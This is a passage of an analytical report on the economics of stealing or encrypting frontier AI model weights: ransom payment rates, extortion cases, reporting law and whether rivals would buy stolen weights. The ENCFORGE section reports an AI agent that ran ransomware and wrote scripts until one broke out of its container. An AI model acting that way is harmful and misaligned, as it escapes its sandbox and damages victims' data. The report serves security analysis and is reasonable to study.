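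A group that runs a model privately can keep that secret, but one that sells access to hundreds of customers has to advertise to strangers, take their money and answer their complaints, and any of them might work for the police or the developer. The developer could buy a subscription, put the same questions to the service and to its own model, and compare the answers. It could then ask the company renting out the chips to shut the servers down. Each time that happened, the group would have to move a file of a terabyte or more to a new provider.

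A smaller, invitation-only service would attract less attention but lose the economies of scale. With 64 subscribers sharing the same two servers, each would have to pay more than $1,700 a month.

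## Do technology companies pay to stop a leak?

Most technology companies refuse to pay. Roughly one victim in six now pays when thieves copy data without encrypting it, and the rate seems to be lower for engineering files than for personal records. Some technology and telecoms companies have paid, including AT&T and PowerSchool, but mainly to protect customer records. A frontier developer that lost only its weights would have less reason to pay.

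### How often victims pay

Coveware's most recent figures are for the third quarter of 2026, when nearly 80% of incidents ended without a payment. Coveware reports that when attackers only stole data, 15% of victims paid in the second quarter, a record low. That share rose slightly in the third quarter, which the firm regards as normal variation. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware* gives Coveware's payment rates from a year earlier as 23% for all cases and 19% for data theft alone. The overall rate includes cases of data theft alone, so victims whose systems were encrypted presumably pay more often than the overall rate.

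Coveware's figures cover only its own clients, who have hired professional help and so hear the arguments against paying. Software services was the largest industry in the second quarter, at 17.2% of cases, which makes the sample more relevant to AI developers than most samples. The median victim had 750 employees, and about a fifth had more than 10,000.

GuidePoint Security found a similar rate among its negotiation clients. Just under 21% of 29 clients paid in the third quarter, compared with 50% of 18 a year earlier (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*). The 21% rate represents about six payments, so one more or one fewer would move it by more than three points. Severe attacks are overrepresented among GuidePoint's cases, and many of its clients have cyber insurance.

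Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, covers a much wider range of victims. It found that 28% of them paid in 2025, a record low, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's earlier rates as 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023 and 63.8% for 2024. The fall of more than half in one year probably overstates the change in victims' behaviour. Claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025, and gangs that invent victims or list old ones again lower the apparent payment rate even when no victim has refused to pay.

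The gangs' total income changed little in 2025. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments, 8% less than its figure for 2024, and expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million as it identifies more of them. Fewer victims paid, but the median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000. That is far below Coveware's median of $400,000, presumably because Chainalysis's data include many small businesses that never hire a negotiator.

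Surveys produce much higher payment rates. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a Sophos survey of organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees in 17 countries, found that 48% of victims whose data the attackers had encrypted paid the ransom. The security company Proofpoint put the share at 54% worldwide and 58% in Britain, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026).

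| Data from | Who is in the sample | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Coveware, third quarter of 2026 | Its own clients | Just over 20% of all cases; slightly more than 15% for data theft alone |
| GuidePoint Security, third quarter of 2026 | 29 negotiation clients, mostly severe cases | Just under 21% |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Victims of claimed attacks, compared with traced payments | 28% |
| Sophos, 2026 | Surveyed organisations with encrypted data | 48% |
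| Proofpoint, 2026 | Surveyed victims of extortion | 54% |

Coveware's payment rate for data theft alone is the best starting point for stolen weights, because a company can still use its model after a thief copies it. The surveys include victims who needed a decryption key to recover their own files, and some cover only such victims.

### Cl0p's shrinking returns

The Cl0p gang has run nearly the same scheme six times since 2021. It uses a previously unknown flaw in one piece of software to copy many companies' data at once, then demands money from each company separately. These campaigns are the closest thing to an experiment on whether victims pay to stop a leak. Coveware estimated the results of the first five from its own cases. The last row of the table comes from GuidePoint Security's count, as reported by Hinton.

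| Campaign | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | Close to 25% |
| GoAnywhere, March 2023 | 100 to 150 | Close to 20% |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | No payments recorded |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | Not estimated | Among the lowest of any Cl0p campaign |
| PTC Windchill, 2026 | About 71 named by late September | No payments confirmed |

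The first campaign probably earned Cl0p tens of millions of dollars, using a flaw that reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. MOVEit may have produced more paying victims, since 2.5% of 2,000 to 3,000 organisations is 50 to 75, compared with 20 to 30 for GoAnywhere. A gang with thousands of victims can still make money at a payment rate that low, but one that has spent months on a single AI developer has only one chance of being paid.

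Coveware explains some of the failures by noting that many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what Cl0p had taken, and that the Cleo files were not very sensitive. But most victims of the Oracle campaign could not tell what they had lost, and the stolen files were often commercially sensitive. In 2021 those conditions would have meant a high payment rate. The victims still refused to pay, and many did not reply.

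The closest comparison with model weights is Windchill, software that companies use to manage product design, because Cl0p took mostly engineering files and specifications. GuidePoint attributes the lack of payments to the kind of data stolen, since intellectual property brings less regulatory pressure than customers' personal details. However, the 71 listed companies are weaker evidence than 71 refusals would be, because gangs often remove a victim's name from the leak site once it pays, or never post it. If 15% of victims had paid quietly, about a dozen companies would be missing from the list, and GuidePoint would have had to miss all of those payments. That is possible, because it sees only part of the market.

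### Coinbase and Salesforce refuse

Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, announced in May 2025 that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support staff to copy customer records. The records covered less than 1% of its monthly users and included names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances, but no passwords or keys. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered a $20 million reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction.

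Coinbase also promised to reimburse customers whom the thieves had tricked into sending them money, and estimated the total cost of the incident at between $180 million and $400 million, far more than the $20 million the thieves demanded. But the company could expect to bear most of that cost even if it paid, because the thieves would still have had the information they needed to pose as Coinbase on the phone.

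In October 2025, Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters demanded that Salesforce, a seller of customer-management software, pay on behalf of its customers, and offered to leave them alone if it did. The group had taken data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, largely by tricking those companies' employees and by abusing a connected application. It opened a leak site naming about 39 of the companies and claimed to hold around a billion records. Salesforce told its customers that it would not negotiate or pay, and maintained that nobody had broken into its own platform. The group then published data from a handful of the companies, including the airline Qantas.

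If Salesforce had paid, it would have taken on the cost of every theft in which a customer's staff were tricked by a phone call, and other gangs would have learned that it pays. Few of the companies on the list seem to have paid either. Coveware says payments were the exception both in these thefts and in the 2024 thefts from customers of Snowflake, a data-storage company.

Nvidia, Grafana and Novo Nordisk, the victims in earlier cases, also refused. Several high-profile organisations turned down major demands in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026). Refusals help push up the number of names on leak sites, which reached a record 2,830 that quarter by Check Point's count (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*).

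### AT&T, PowerSchool and Instructure make deals

The American phone company AT&T was one of the Snowflake customers that paid. The thieves had records of whom nearly all its mobile customers had called and texted over about six months of 2022, but not the content of the messages. Wired reported in July 2024 that AT&T had paid a hacker about $370,000 in bitcoin that May, after an initial demand of $1 million, and had received a video that appeared to show the files being deleted. In November, a hacker posted what he said were AT&T call logs belonging to Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

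PowerSchool, which makes software that schools use to keep student records, paid a ransom after a break-in in December 2024 and received a video of the stolen data being deleted. In May 2025, school districts in the United States and Canada received new demands from someone holding samples of the same data. PowerSchool then publicly confirmed the payment, saying it had acted in the interest of students and schools. US prosecutors charged Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old student, over the theft and a demand for about $2.85 million. They said the theft involved data on more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. Lane pleaded guilty and was sentenced to four years in prison.

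The clearest case from 2026 also concerns schools. At the start of May, ShinyHunters stole data from Instructure, whose Canvas platform handles coursework and grades for thousands of schools and universities. The group returned on 7 May and posted a ransom message on Canvas, and Instructure took the platform offline just before final exams. ShinyHunters claimed to have data on 275 million people at nearly 9,000 institutions, and demanded money from each institution.

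Instructure announced on 11 May that it had reached an agreement with the intruder, ShinyHunters, covering all of its customers. The deal came hours after a US House committee said it would investigate the breach. The Record's *Instructure pays ransom after Canvas incident as Congress announces investigation* calls the deal a ransom payment, but the company did not say whether it had paid (Chan, 2026, *Deal reached with hackers to delete data stolen from the Canvas*). A payment is by far the most likely explanation, since ShinyHunters had little reason to settle for anything else.

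GuidePoint later counted attacks by six separate groups on six more education technology platforms. It is unknown whether Instructure's deal encouraged any of the groups, but it is unlikely to have deterred them.

The software company Klue may also have paid. A second gang obtained the data that a group called Icarus had stolen from Klue, listed 195 affected customers, and said that Klue had paid Icarus. TechCrunch could not verify that claim of payment. The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it* reports that Icarus told Klue the second gang got the files through a mistake by Icarus's operator.

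### Promises that nobody can check

A victim who pays for stolen data to be deleted can't verify the deletion, whereas a decryption key can be tested. The victim receives a video or, in Instructure's case, "shred logs", neither of which shows whether the thief made another copy first. Even an honest thief can't guarantee that partners, affiliates and other intruders have no copies. Instructure admitted this when it announced its deal.

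Gangs used to argue that their reputations kept them honest. Many advisers accepted this until police seized LockBit's servers and found that it had kept data from victims who had paid. The claim had seemed to hold because few victims saw their files published soon after paying. Coveware points out that before the seizure, nobody could see that the gang still had the data.

A gang's reputation matters even less now that the market has split among many groups, because a gang that may not exist in a year has little to lose by selling the data after the victim pays. GuidePoint counted a record 112 active groups in the third quarter of 2026. The ten largest groups made up less than half of the activity that Check Point observed, and no single group accounted for more than 6% of Coveware's cases.

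Paying doesn't reliably keep a breach secret either. Silent Ransom, the group that sends people into law offices, earned unusually large sums by threatening to publish clients' confidential papers. Payments to the group helped raise Coveware's average ransom payment to $1.88 million in the second quarter, although the median was only $150,000. Someone later leaked the group's internal chats, revealing the identities of several victims who had paid to keep their breaches secret.

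Paying also doesn't always end the extortion. In a Proofpoint survey, 22% of British victims who paid faced further extortion. The survey doesn't show how many would have faced it without paying, so it can't settle whether paying makes further extortion more likely.

### Pressure on the people who decide

Companies sometimes pay for reasons that have little to do with the data. Krebs on Security reported in February 2026 that some victims of Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters were paying, perhaps as much to stop attacks on executives and their families as to contain the leak. The group's members had harassed executives' children and threatened company boards. In a survey by the security company Semperis, other victims described pressure on employees and their relatives (THE Journal, *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families*, 2026).

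Allison Nixon, who tracks the group, advises victims to send only one refusal. In Nixon's view, each further reply shows the attackers that their threats are working. The harassment ends once they lose interest, but nothing the company does can undo the theft. A commenter on that article objected that nobody had published evidence of the group breaking its agreements. That is a fair point about the evidence, but Nixon's advice would make sense even if the group usually kept its word.

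The threat of lawsuits also pushes companies towards paying. FulcrumSec described Novo Nordisk's security as "absolutely catastrophic", and Uren reads this as an attempt to interest lawyers who bring class actions. FulcrumSec also gives journalists and researchers finished reports on its victims. DragonForce, a ransomware group, tells victims that it has lawyers on staff, to suggest that it knows their legal exposure.

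The legal threat is less effective than it once was. Paying doesn't remove the duty to notify regulators and customers, and Coveware says it doesn't meaningfully reduce the chance of a lawsuit either. Companies that learn this from their lawyers have one less reason to pay. The FBI and other police forces also advise against paying.

### What the law allows

Paying a ransom is legal for most private companies, but sanctions can make a particular payment illegal. The US Treasury warned in an advisory updated in September 2021 that it can penalise a company for paying someone on its sanctions list even if the company didn't know who was receiving the money. It can also penalise insurers, negotiators and banks that help with the payment. The Treasury treats a prompt report to the police as a strong reason for leniency.

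Victims seldom know exactly who they are dealing with, so the rule makes every payment somewhat risky. The risk is highest with Russian-speaking gangs. The US has sanctioned the group Evil Corp and LockBit's leader, Dmitry Khoroshev. According to Uren, the EU and Britain announced their first joint cyber sanctions in July 2026, which list Russian criminals as well as state actors. The young English speakers behind many data thefts are less likely to be on a sanctions list, but a company can't check who is behind an anonymous Telegram account.

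In July 2025, after a consultation earlier that year, the British government said it intended to go further and ban ransom payments by public bodies and by operators of critical national infrastructure, such as energy and water suppliers. Other organisations would have to tell the government before paying, so that officials could warn them if the money might go to a sanctioned group. These measures require legislation. Britain has counted data centres as critical infrastructure since 2024, so a ban might cover a company that houses a model's servers but not the developer that owns the model.

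Other governments have mostly required victims to disclose payments or restricted payments by public bodies. Since May 2025, Australia has required businesses above a modest turnover to report any ransom payment within 72 hours. North Carolina and Florida forbid their public agencies to pay. None of these rules would stop an American AI developer from paying a gang that isn't under sanctions, though a developer operating in Australia might have to report the payment to the government there.

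### Payers, refusers and AI developers

The companies that paid seem to have believed that money could still buy something. AT&T paid before the public knew about the theft, and the price was trivial for a company of its size. Instructure had millions of students locked out during exam season, and its customers were receiving demands of their own. PowerSchool wanted to protect children's records and hoped the thieves would keep their word. Coinbase and Salesforce both refused to pay even though customers' records were at stake, so personal data doesn't distinguish the companies that paid from those that refused. Coinbase's thieves could use the data whatever they promised, and Salesforce would have been paying for breaches it considered its customers' responsibility.

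In most respects, a frontier developer that lost only its weights would resemble the companies that refused to pay. Its service would keep running, and it would have no stolen customer records to report. It would be a large company with experienced lawyers, and Coveware finds that large companies are increasingly unwilling to pay millions when their systems still work. A payment to criminals would also be awkward to explain to governments already worried about the developer's security. Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) accuses gangs that chase only big companies of "shiny object syndrome" and notes that their attacks cost far more than Akira's high-volume approach, which gets an above-average share of victims to pay.

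A reasonable first estimate of the chance that a developer pays, for the ransom term (R) in the ledger, is therefore 5 to 15%. This starts from Coveware's payment rate for data theft and adjusts it down for the Windchill case. The estimate is rough because no known victim has held a secret as expensive as a frontier model, and a developer might care more about keeping its model secret than a manufacturer does about its drawings.

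An AI developer would be more likely to pay if the thieves took its stored user conversations as well as the weights. Those conversations can include medical worries, legal problems and company secrets, so the thieves could make the sort of threat that AT&T and PowerSchool paid to stop.

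## Would stolen or destroyed weights give more leverage than other data?

Stolen weights would support a larger ransom demand than customer records, but they probably wouldn't make the victim more likely to pay. A leak could cost a frontier developer billions of dollars, but paying a ransom would do little to prevent one. The developer couldn't check that the thieves had deleted their copy, would probably have to report the theft anyway, and might damage its relations with governments by paying. Threatening to destroy the weights gives even less leverage over a developer that keeps an offline copy.

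### What a developer stands to lose

Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its November 2026 stock-market listing that training a frontier model takes weeks or months and costs many millions of dollars (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). If a thief copies the model, the developer still has it and doesn't have to pay for training again. A competitor that bought the copy would save roughly the cost of training, so that cost matters more to the sale price than to the ransom.

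If its weights leak, the developer does lose its position as the only seller. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic warned in its S-1 prospectus that copies of its models could erode what sets it apart and let competitors launch cheaper products, as summarised by Zhou (2026) in *The China Clause*. Anthropic would keep most of its revenue after a leak, because big customers also pay for reliability and support, and a law-abiding cloud company couldn't sell access to a stolen model. But losing even 2% of that quarter's revenue would mean losing $336 million.

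A leak could also hurt people outside the company. Claude Mythos was the first model that Anthropic publicly judged too risky to release (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*), and a thief who published its weights would override that decision. Anthropic has warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company would normally consider only the harm that came back to it through lawsuits, regulation or lost trust. Anthropic's directors have to weigh the interests of everyone the company affects, so they might consider more of the harm, and a group that understood this could threaten to endanger the public.

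Developers also face pressure from shareholders. If a developer is worth $1 trillion, a 1% fall in its share price is a loss of $10 billion, far more than any ransom in the cases above. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4% after its third-quarter revenue disappointed traders, and a theft of its best model could easily cause as large a fall. However, investors would be reacting to news of the theft, so paying a ransom can't prevent the fall if the company has to announce the theft.

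Anthropic told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model (the long first stage of training) for more than a month while it strengthened its safeguards against theft. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had moved the start from November to January to improve both its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). The two statements probably describe the same delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted it. A delay this long in such a close race must have cost Anthropic far more than a typical ransom. But it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would pay one, because better security prevents thefts and a ransom mostly doesn't undo them.

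### The most a victim should pay

A ransom is worth paying only to the extent that it makes a leak less likely. Write L for the developer's loss if the weights leak. If the developer refuses to pay, its expected loss is the chance of a leak after a refusal, multiplied by L. If it pays, its expected loss is the chance of a leak after a payment, multiplied by L, plus the ransom itself. Paying is therefore cheaper only if the ransom is below this limit:

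most it should pay = (chance of a leak if it refuses − chance if it pays) × L

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leak would cost the developer $1 billion and that paying the ransom cuts the chance of a leak from 90% to 60%. The developer should then pay at most 30% of $1 billion, or $300 million. The table holds the chance of a leak without payment at 90% and varies the chance after payment. The last column shows the same calculation for less valuable data, such as customer records whose publication would cost the victim $50 million.

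| Chance of a leak after paying | Most to pay if a leak costs $1 billion | Most to pay if a leak costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $300 million | $15 million |
| 80% | $100 million | $5 million |
| 88% | $20 million | $1 million |
| 90% | Nothing | Nothing |

A group that can credibly promise to delete $50 million worth of records can get nearly as much as an untrusted group that holds a $1 billion model, because the size of a loss matters very little when paying doesn't change the odds of that loss.

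Paying a thief to delete stolen data probably works less well for weights than for customer records. A thief who deletes customer records after being paid gives up little, because stolen personal data is cheap and plentiful. A thief with frontier weights has more reason to break the promise, because they may be able to sell a copy privately for millions, and the victim might never find out.

Weights do give the thief one advantage, because the threat is easy to prove. The developer can check a sample of the stolen weights against its own copy in seconds, whereas many of Cl0p's victims couldn't tell what they had lost. But a sample would prove only that the group had been inside the developer's systems, not that it had the whole model, and a group with only part of the model would have a strong incentive to lie.

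The formula also leaves out the costs of paying beyond the ransom itself. Other gangs may learn that the company pays, its lawyers have to check whether sanctions prohibit the payment, and its customers and regulators may be angry if they find out. These costs reduce the limit. If they added up to $50 million, the developer in the third row of the table, with a limit of $20 million, would do better to refuse any price.

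### How quickly the loss shrinks

A stolen model loses value every month because its developer and competitors keep releasing better ones. Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to customers' dislike of several of its models and to a strong competitor from OpenAI, so a developer's lead can weaken within a quarter. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic predicted that many other companies might have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without similar safeguards. If that is right, a leak of Mythos would mostly give people access to such a model a year or less before they would have had it anyway.

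Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the loss from a leak halves every six months. A leak that would cost $1 billion today would cost about $790 million in two months and $250 million in a year. A developer that kept the thieves talking for two months would cut its possible loss by about a fifth without paying anything. FulcrumSec complained that Novo Nordisk had strung it along, and stalling would work much better with a frontier model than with a drug recipe.

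The best argument for paying is that it could delay a leak, whereas the limit above treats a leak next year as if it were as bad as a leak tomorrow. Suppose a leak now would cost the developer $1 billion, but a leak in a year would cost it $250 million. If it refuses to pay and faces a 90% chance of a leak now, its average loss is $900 million. If it pays and still faces a 60% chance of a leak a year later, its average loss is $150 million. On these assumptions, it should be willing to pay up to $750 million.

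Paying a ransom might delay publication of stolen weights, since few of LockBit's paying victims saw their files published soon after they paid. But a private buyer would want the model while it was new, and the thief could sell to that buyer the day after collecting the ransom. Paying would therefore do very little for developers who worry mostly about foreign states. The thief could also come back months later with the same threat, as someone did to the school districts that used PowerSchool.

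An unreleased model gives extortionists much more leverage than one that customers have been using for months. All of its sales are still to come, no competitor has matched it yet, and software companies haven't had time to fix the flaws it could find. But it should be harder to steal, since it doesn't have to be on servers that handle public requests.

### Reporting a theft of weights

When a group threatens to publish stolen data, victims pay partly to keep the theft secret, so a developer that must report it would get little secrecy by paying. The rules on reporting stolen weights vary widely.

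| Rule | When a theft of weights counts | Deadline | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's emergency office, or the police or a safety agency in urgent cases |
| EU Code of Practice | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes copying weights out | 5 days | The EU's AI Office |
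| US rule for listed companies | If the company judges that it matters to investors | Four business days after that judgement | The public |

SB 53 is California's 2025 law on frontier AI. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), unauthorised access to weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. Read literally, the urgent 24-hour reporting rule also covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. A gang could therefore hold the complete weights of a dangerous model and threaten to publish them, and the developer would not have to report it to California until somebody was injured.

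The law's other main trigger is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from one incident. The California State Assembly notes that lost equity value is not property damage, so a collapse in the developer's share price wouldn't count. The public can't get a developer's report through a records request, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

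SB 53 still makes secrecy risky because it bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. A developer that secretly paid a ransom and kept assuring the public that its models were secure could break that rule.

The EU's rules are stricter. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious breach, which expressly includes stolen weights, even if nobody is hurt, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The developer has to send what it knows and record what it doesn't know yet. FulcrumSec and Novo Nordisk negotiated for eight days, so a developer in similar talks would have to report before the talks ended.

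The code is voluntary, and when it appeared in 2025 the law firm Latham & Watkins noted that its criteria for reporting serious incidents were unclear. Meta refused to sign it, according to ITPro. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the AI Office could start enforcing the AI Act's rules for new models in August 2026 and for older ones in August 2027. A signatory that hid a theft would now be taking a real legal risk.

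Reports to the EU's AI Office don't have to become public, so a gang could still offer to keep the theft secret from customers and investors. That offer is worth much less under the US disclosure rule for listed companies, which Anthropic has had to follow since November. However, the US Attorney General can let a company delay an announcement that would seriously threaten national security or public safety. AT&T got such a delay in May 2024, the same month it paid its hacker. Officials might well grant one for stolen frontier weights, but the government would then know about the theft and be watching the developer's negotiations with the gang.

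### What governments might do

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. Anthropic suspended all customers' access and restored it after the department lifted the restrictions, according to Zhou. The dispute seems to have been about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that competitors' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without a bypass. Dozens of security executives signed a letter taking a similar view.

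If officials took two models away from every customer over a disputed flaw, they would probably react at least as strongly to a criminal group with a complete copy. The developer cannot repair the safeguards on a stolen copy. Anthropic would also enter such a crisis on bad terms with part of the government. The Pentagon has labelled the company a supply-chain risk, an appeals court upheld the label in September, and the prospectus raises the possibility of nationalisation, according to Nolan. A secret payment that later came out would help anyone who wanted the state to take control of the company's models.

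A government might instead quietly tolerate a payment if the leaked model could find flaws in widely used software and the payment gave officials a few months to fix them. Officials might equally prefer to hunt the thieves. The gang would then face intelligence agencies as well as the police, which would greatly raise the risk of arrest (A in the ledger). No public case shows which of these a government would choose.

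The ransom (R) is therefore a poor reason to plan an attack on a frontier developer. If a group has a 3% chance of getting the weights out and a 10% chance that the developer then pays $25 million, the sum FulcrumSec asked for, its expected ransom is $75,000. At those odds, it would need a payment of about $333 million to cover a $1 million budget from ransom alone. A group that finds weights by accident in a badly protected account has spent almost nothing and already has the files, so its expected ransom is 10% of $25 million, or $2.5 million, about six times Coveware's median payment.

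### Ransomware that encrypts AI models

Criminals can also extort a model's owner by making the model unusable. In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig described ENCFORGE, ransomware written to encrypt AI models and the files around them. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) links ENCFORGE to an attacker that Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER, which uses an AI agent to do its hacking. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) describes JADEPUFFER's earlier campaign as the first documented case of a language model running a ransomware attack from start to finish.

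Both attacks exploited Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on language models. Its older versions let anyone on the internet run code on the server without logging in. In the first attack, the agent encrypted a database with a key that it never stored, so a victim who paid couldn't have got the data back. In the second, it tried to download ENCFORGE from inside a container, an isolated part of the server where the application runs. When the download failed, the agent wrote and corrected six scripts in under five and a half minutes, until one of them broke out of the container and ran ENCFORGE on the server itself.

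ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file types, including model weights in nearly every common format, training checkpoints and training datasets. It encrypts only parts of each file, which saves a lot of time on large ones. In its ransom note, the group gives the victim seven days to email before it deletes the key. ENCFORGE can't steal files because it has no code for sending them over a network. Sysdig found no leak site.

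There is very little evidence of damage. The Hacker News points out that Sysdig described a single session, didn't name the organisation, and didn't say how many files the attacker encrypted. The server may have been a decoy. Clark mentions text planted there for the agent to read, and the server still had the same vulnerability after Sysdig's first report.

Sysdig estimates that rebuilding one model would cost $75,000 to $500,000 in computing and engineers' time. This is for a typical company's fine-tuned model, an existing model trained further on the company's own data. A frontier model would cost far more. Sysdig sells protection against such attacks, so it has no reason to underestimate the cost, but its estimate is still in the range of ordinary ransoms. If rebuilding costs $500,000 and a purchased key works 80% of the time (an invented figure), it would be worth paying up to $400,000,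 which matches Coveware's recent median. Companies often keep several models on the same storage, which would multiply the bill, and a company that also lost its training data would have to reconstruct that first.

Encrypting or destroying a model's weights gives an attacker no leverage over anyone with a good backup. Clark writes that encrypted models can't be restored, but accepts that a backup returns a company to the date when it was made. That is enough for a finished model, because its weights don't change after training ends. A model still in training would lose only the work since its last saved checkpoint. The Hacker News recommends keeping copies offline or in storage that nobody can alter. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB fits on one ordinary external drive, so a developer that has spent millions on training has no good reason not to keep a copy in a safe. A frontier developer also runs its models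 in many data centres, and an attacker would have to encrypt the copies in all of them.

Shutting down the service would hurt far more than encrypting the weights. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged more than $180 million a day, and Instructure seems to have paid when its platform went offline just before exams. But that leverage comes from the interruption, so a group could get it by disabling the login system without touching a model.

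Backups don't help against publication of the weights. The developer still has its file, but it is no longer the only holder, and restoring a copy can't change that. Each backup also makes theft slightly easier, since it is another copy to find. A developer can limit this risk by encrypting its offline copy and keeping the key somewhere else.

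## Would a rival company buy stolen weights?

A group that can't collect a ransom could offer the weights to a competitor of the developer, which would have the chips and engineers to use them. Large American and European companies would almost certainly refuse, because buying stolen secrets is a crime that is hard to hide and would let the seller blackmail the buyer. Chinese developers have less to fear from American courts, but they can already learn a lot from a rival's model by collecting its answers, at much lower risk.

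### The letter to PepsiCo

In May 2006, PepsiCo received a letter from someone who claimed to hold a senior job at Coca-Cola and offered confidential information. PepsiCo gave Coca-Cola a copy, Coca-Cola called the FBI, and an undercover agent posed as a buyer, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Feds Make Three Arrests* (2006).

Dirk was Ibrahim Dimson, and his source was Joya Williams, an executive's assistant at Coca-Cola in Atlanta. Security cameras filmed her stuffing documents into bags. Dimson sent 14 pages of genuine documents as proof and asked for $10,000, writing that he needed to "see some type of seriousness". At Atlanta airport he handed over more papers and a sample of an unreleased drink. The agent gave him $30,000 and promised another $45,000 once the sample passed testing. The agent then offered $1.5 million for everything else, and the FBI arrested Dimson, Williams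 and a go-between on the day of the sale. Williams got eight years in prison and Dimson five, according to the department's *Ex-Employee of the Coca Cola Company and Co-Defendant Sentenced* (2007).

PepsiCo alerted Coca-Cola when it was offered stolen Coke secrets, according to Fox News' *Pepsi Alerted Coca-Cola to Stolen Coke Secrets Offer*. "Competition can sometimes be fierce, but also must be fair and legal," a Pepsi spokesman said. PepsiCo gave up little by refusing, since it already knew how to make and sell soft drinks. A frontier model would tempt a competitor far more. The case is public only because PepsiCo reported it, and a company that accepted such an offer would have told nobody.

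### What a buyer risks

Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a person who buys or possesses a trade secret knowing that it was stolen can go to prison for up to ten years. The U.S. Code (2021) sets the maximum fine for a company at $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater. If the theft benefits a foreign government, the $5 million rises to $10 million, and that section of the code includes the research costs the thief avoided in the secret's value. By that measure, a company that skipped a $200 million training run could face a fine of $600 million.

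Weights would very likely qualify as a trade secret, because the law protects valuable information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The owner can sue for its losses or for a reasonable royalty. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add a penalty of up to twice the damages, under *18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings*. Motorola won the maximum penalty against Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios that had copied its technology. An appeals court upheld $135.8 million in compensation and $271.6 million in punitive damages, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024). It also told the trial judge to reconsider a permanent ban on using the stolen material. A ban like that could stop an AI company from offering its main product and perhaps every later model built from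 it.

A company that buys from an extortion group gives professional blackmailers a secret to threaten it with. The group could keep coming back for more money, and the most it could ask for would depend on what exposure would cost the buyer, not on the price of the files. If police caught the group, its members could offer the buyer's name in return for shorter sentences. Dimson's go-between pleaded guilty and testified at Williams's trial.

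The buyer's own staff could also expose the purchase. Engineers who load the model will know that their company never trained it, and some will eventually leave for a competitor, possibly the one that lost the weights.

### How a developer might recognise its model

If the buyer published the stolen model's weights, the developer could compare them with its own. Ordinary further training changes the weights only a little, so the copy would still closely match the original, number for number. Separately trained models don't match in this way, even if they have the same design.

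If the buyer only sold access to its model, the developer would have to compare the two models' answers. It could send both thousands of strange prompts with the randomness turned down and look for the same odd mistakes. It could also train its own model in advance to give a secret response to a meaningless phrase, one that no other model would give. A careful buyer would try to erase these signs through further training, which could weaken or remove them.

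Similar answers alone wouldn't prove that a company had used stolen weights, because a model trained on Claude's answers also picks up some of Claude's habits and may even call itself Claude. A company that used stolen weights only in private, to write training examples for its own model, could say it had only collected a rival's answers, as many companies do. The developer would probably need evidence from inside the buyer, such as an employee's account, a record of the payment or the original files.

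### Selling something the buyer can't inspect

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling information. A buyer can't tell what the information is worth without seeing it, but after seeing it no longer needs to pay. Dimson had to send real documents before anyone would take him seriously, and he then had to rely on the buyer's goodwill to get the $10,000 he wanted for them.

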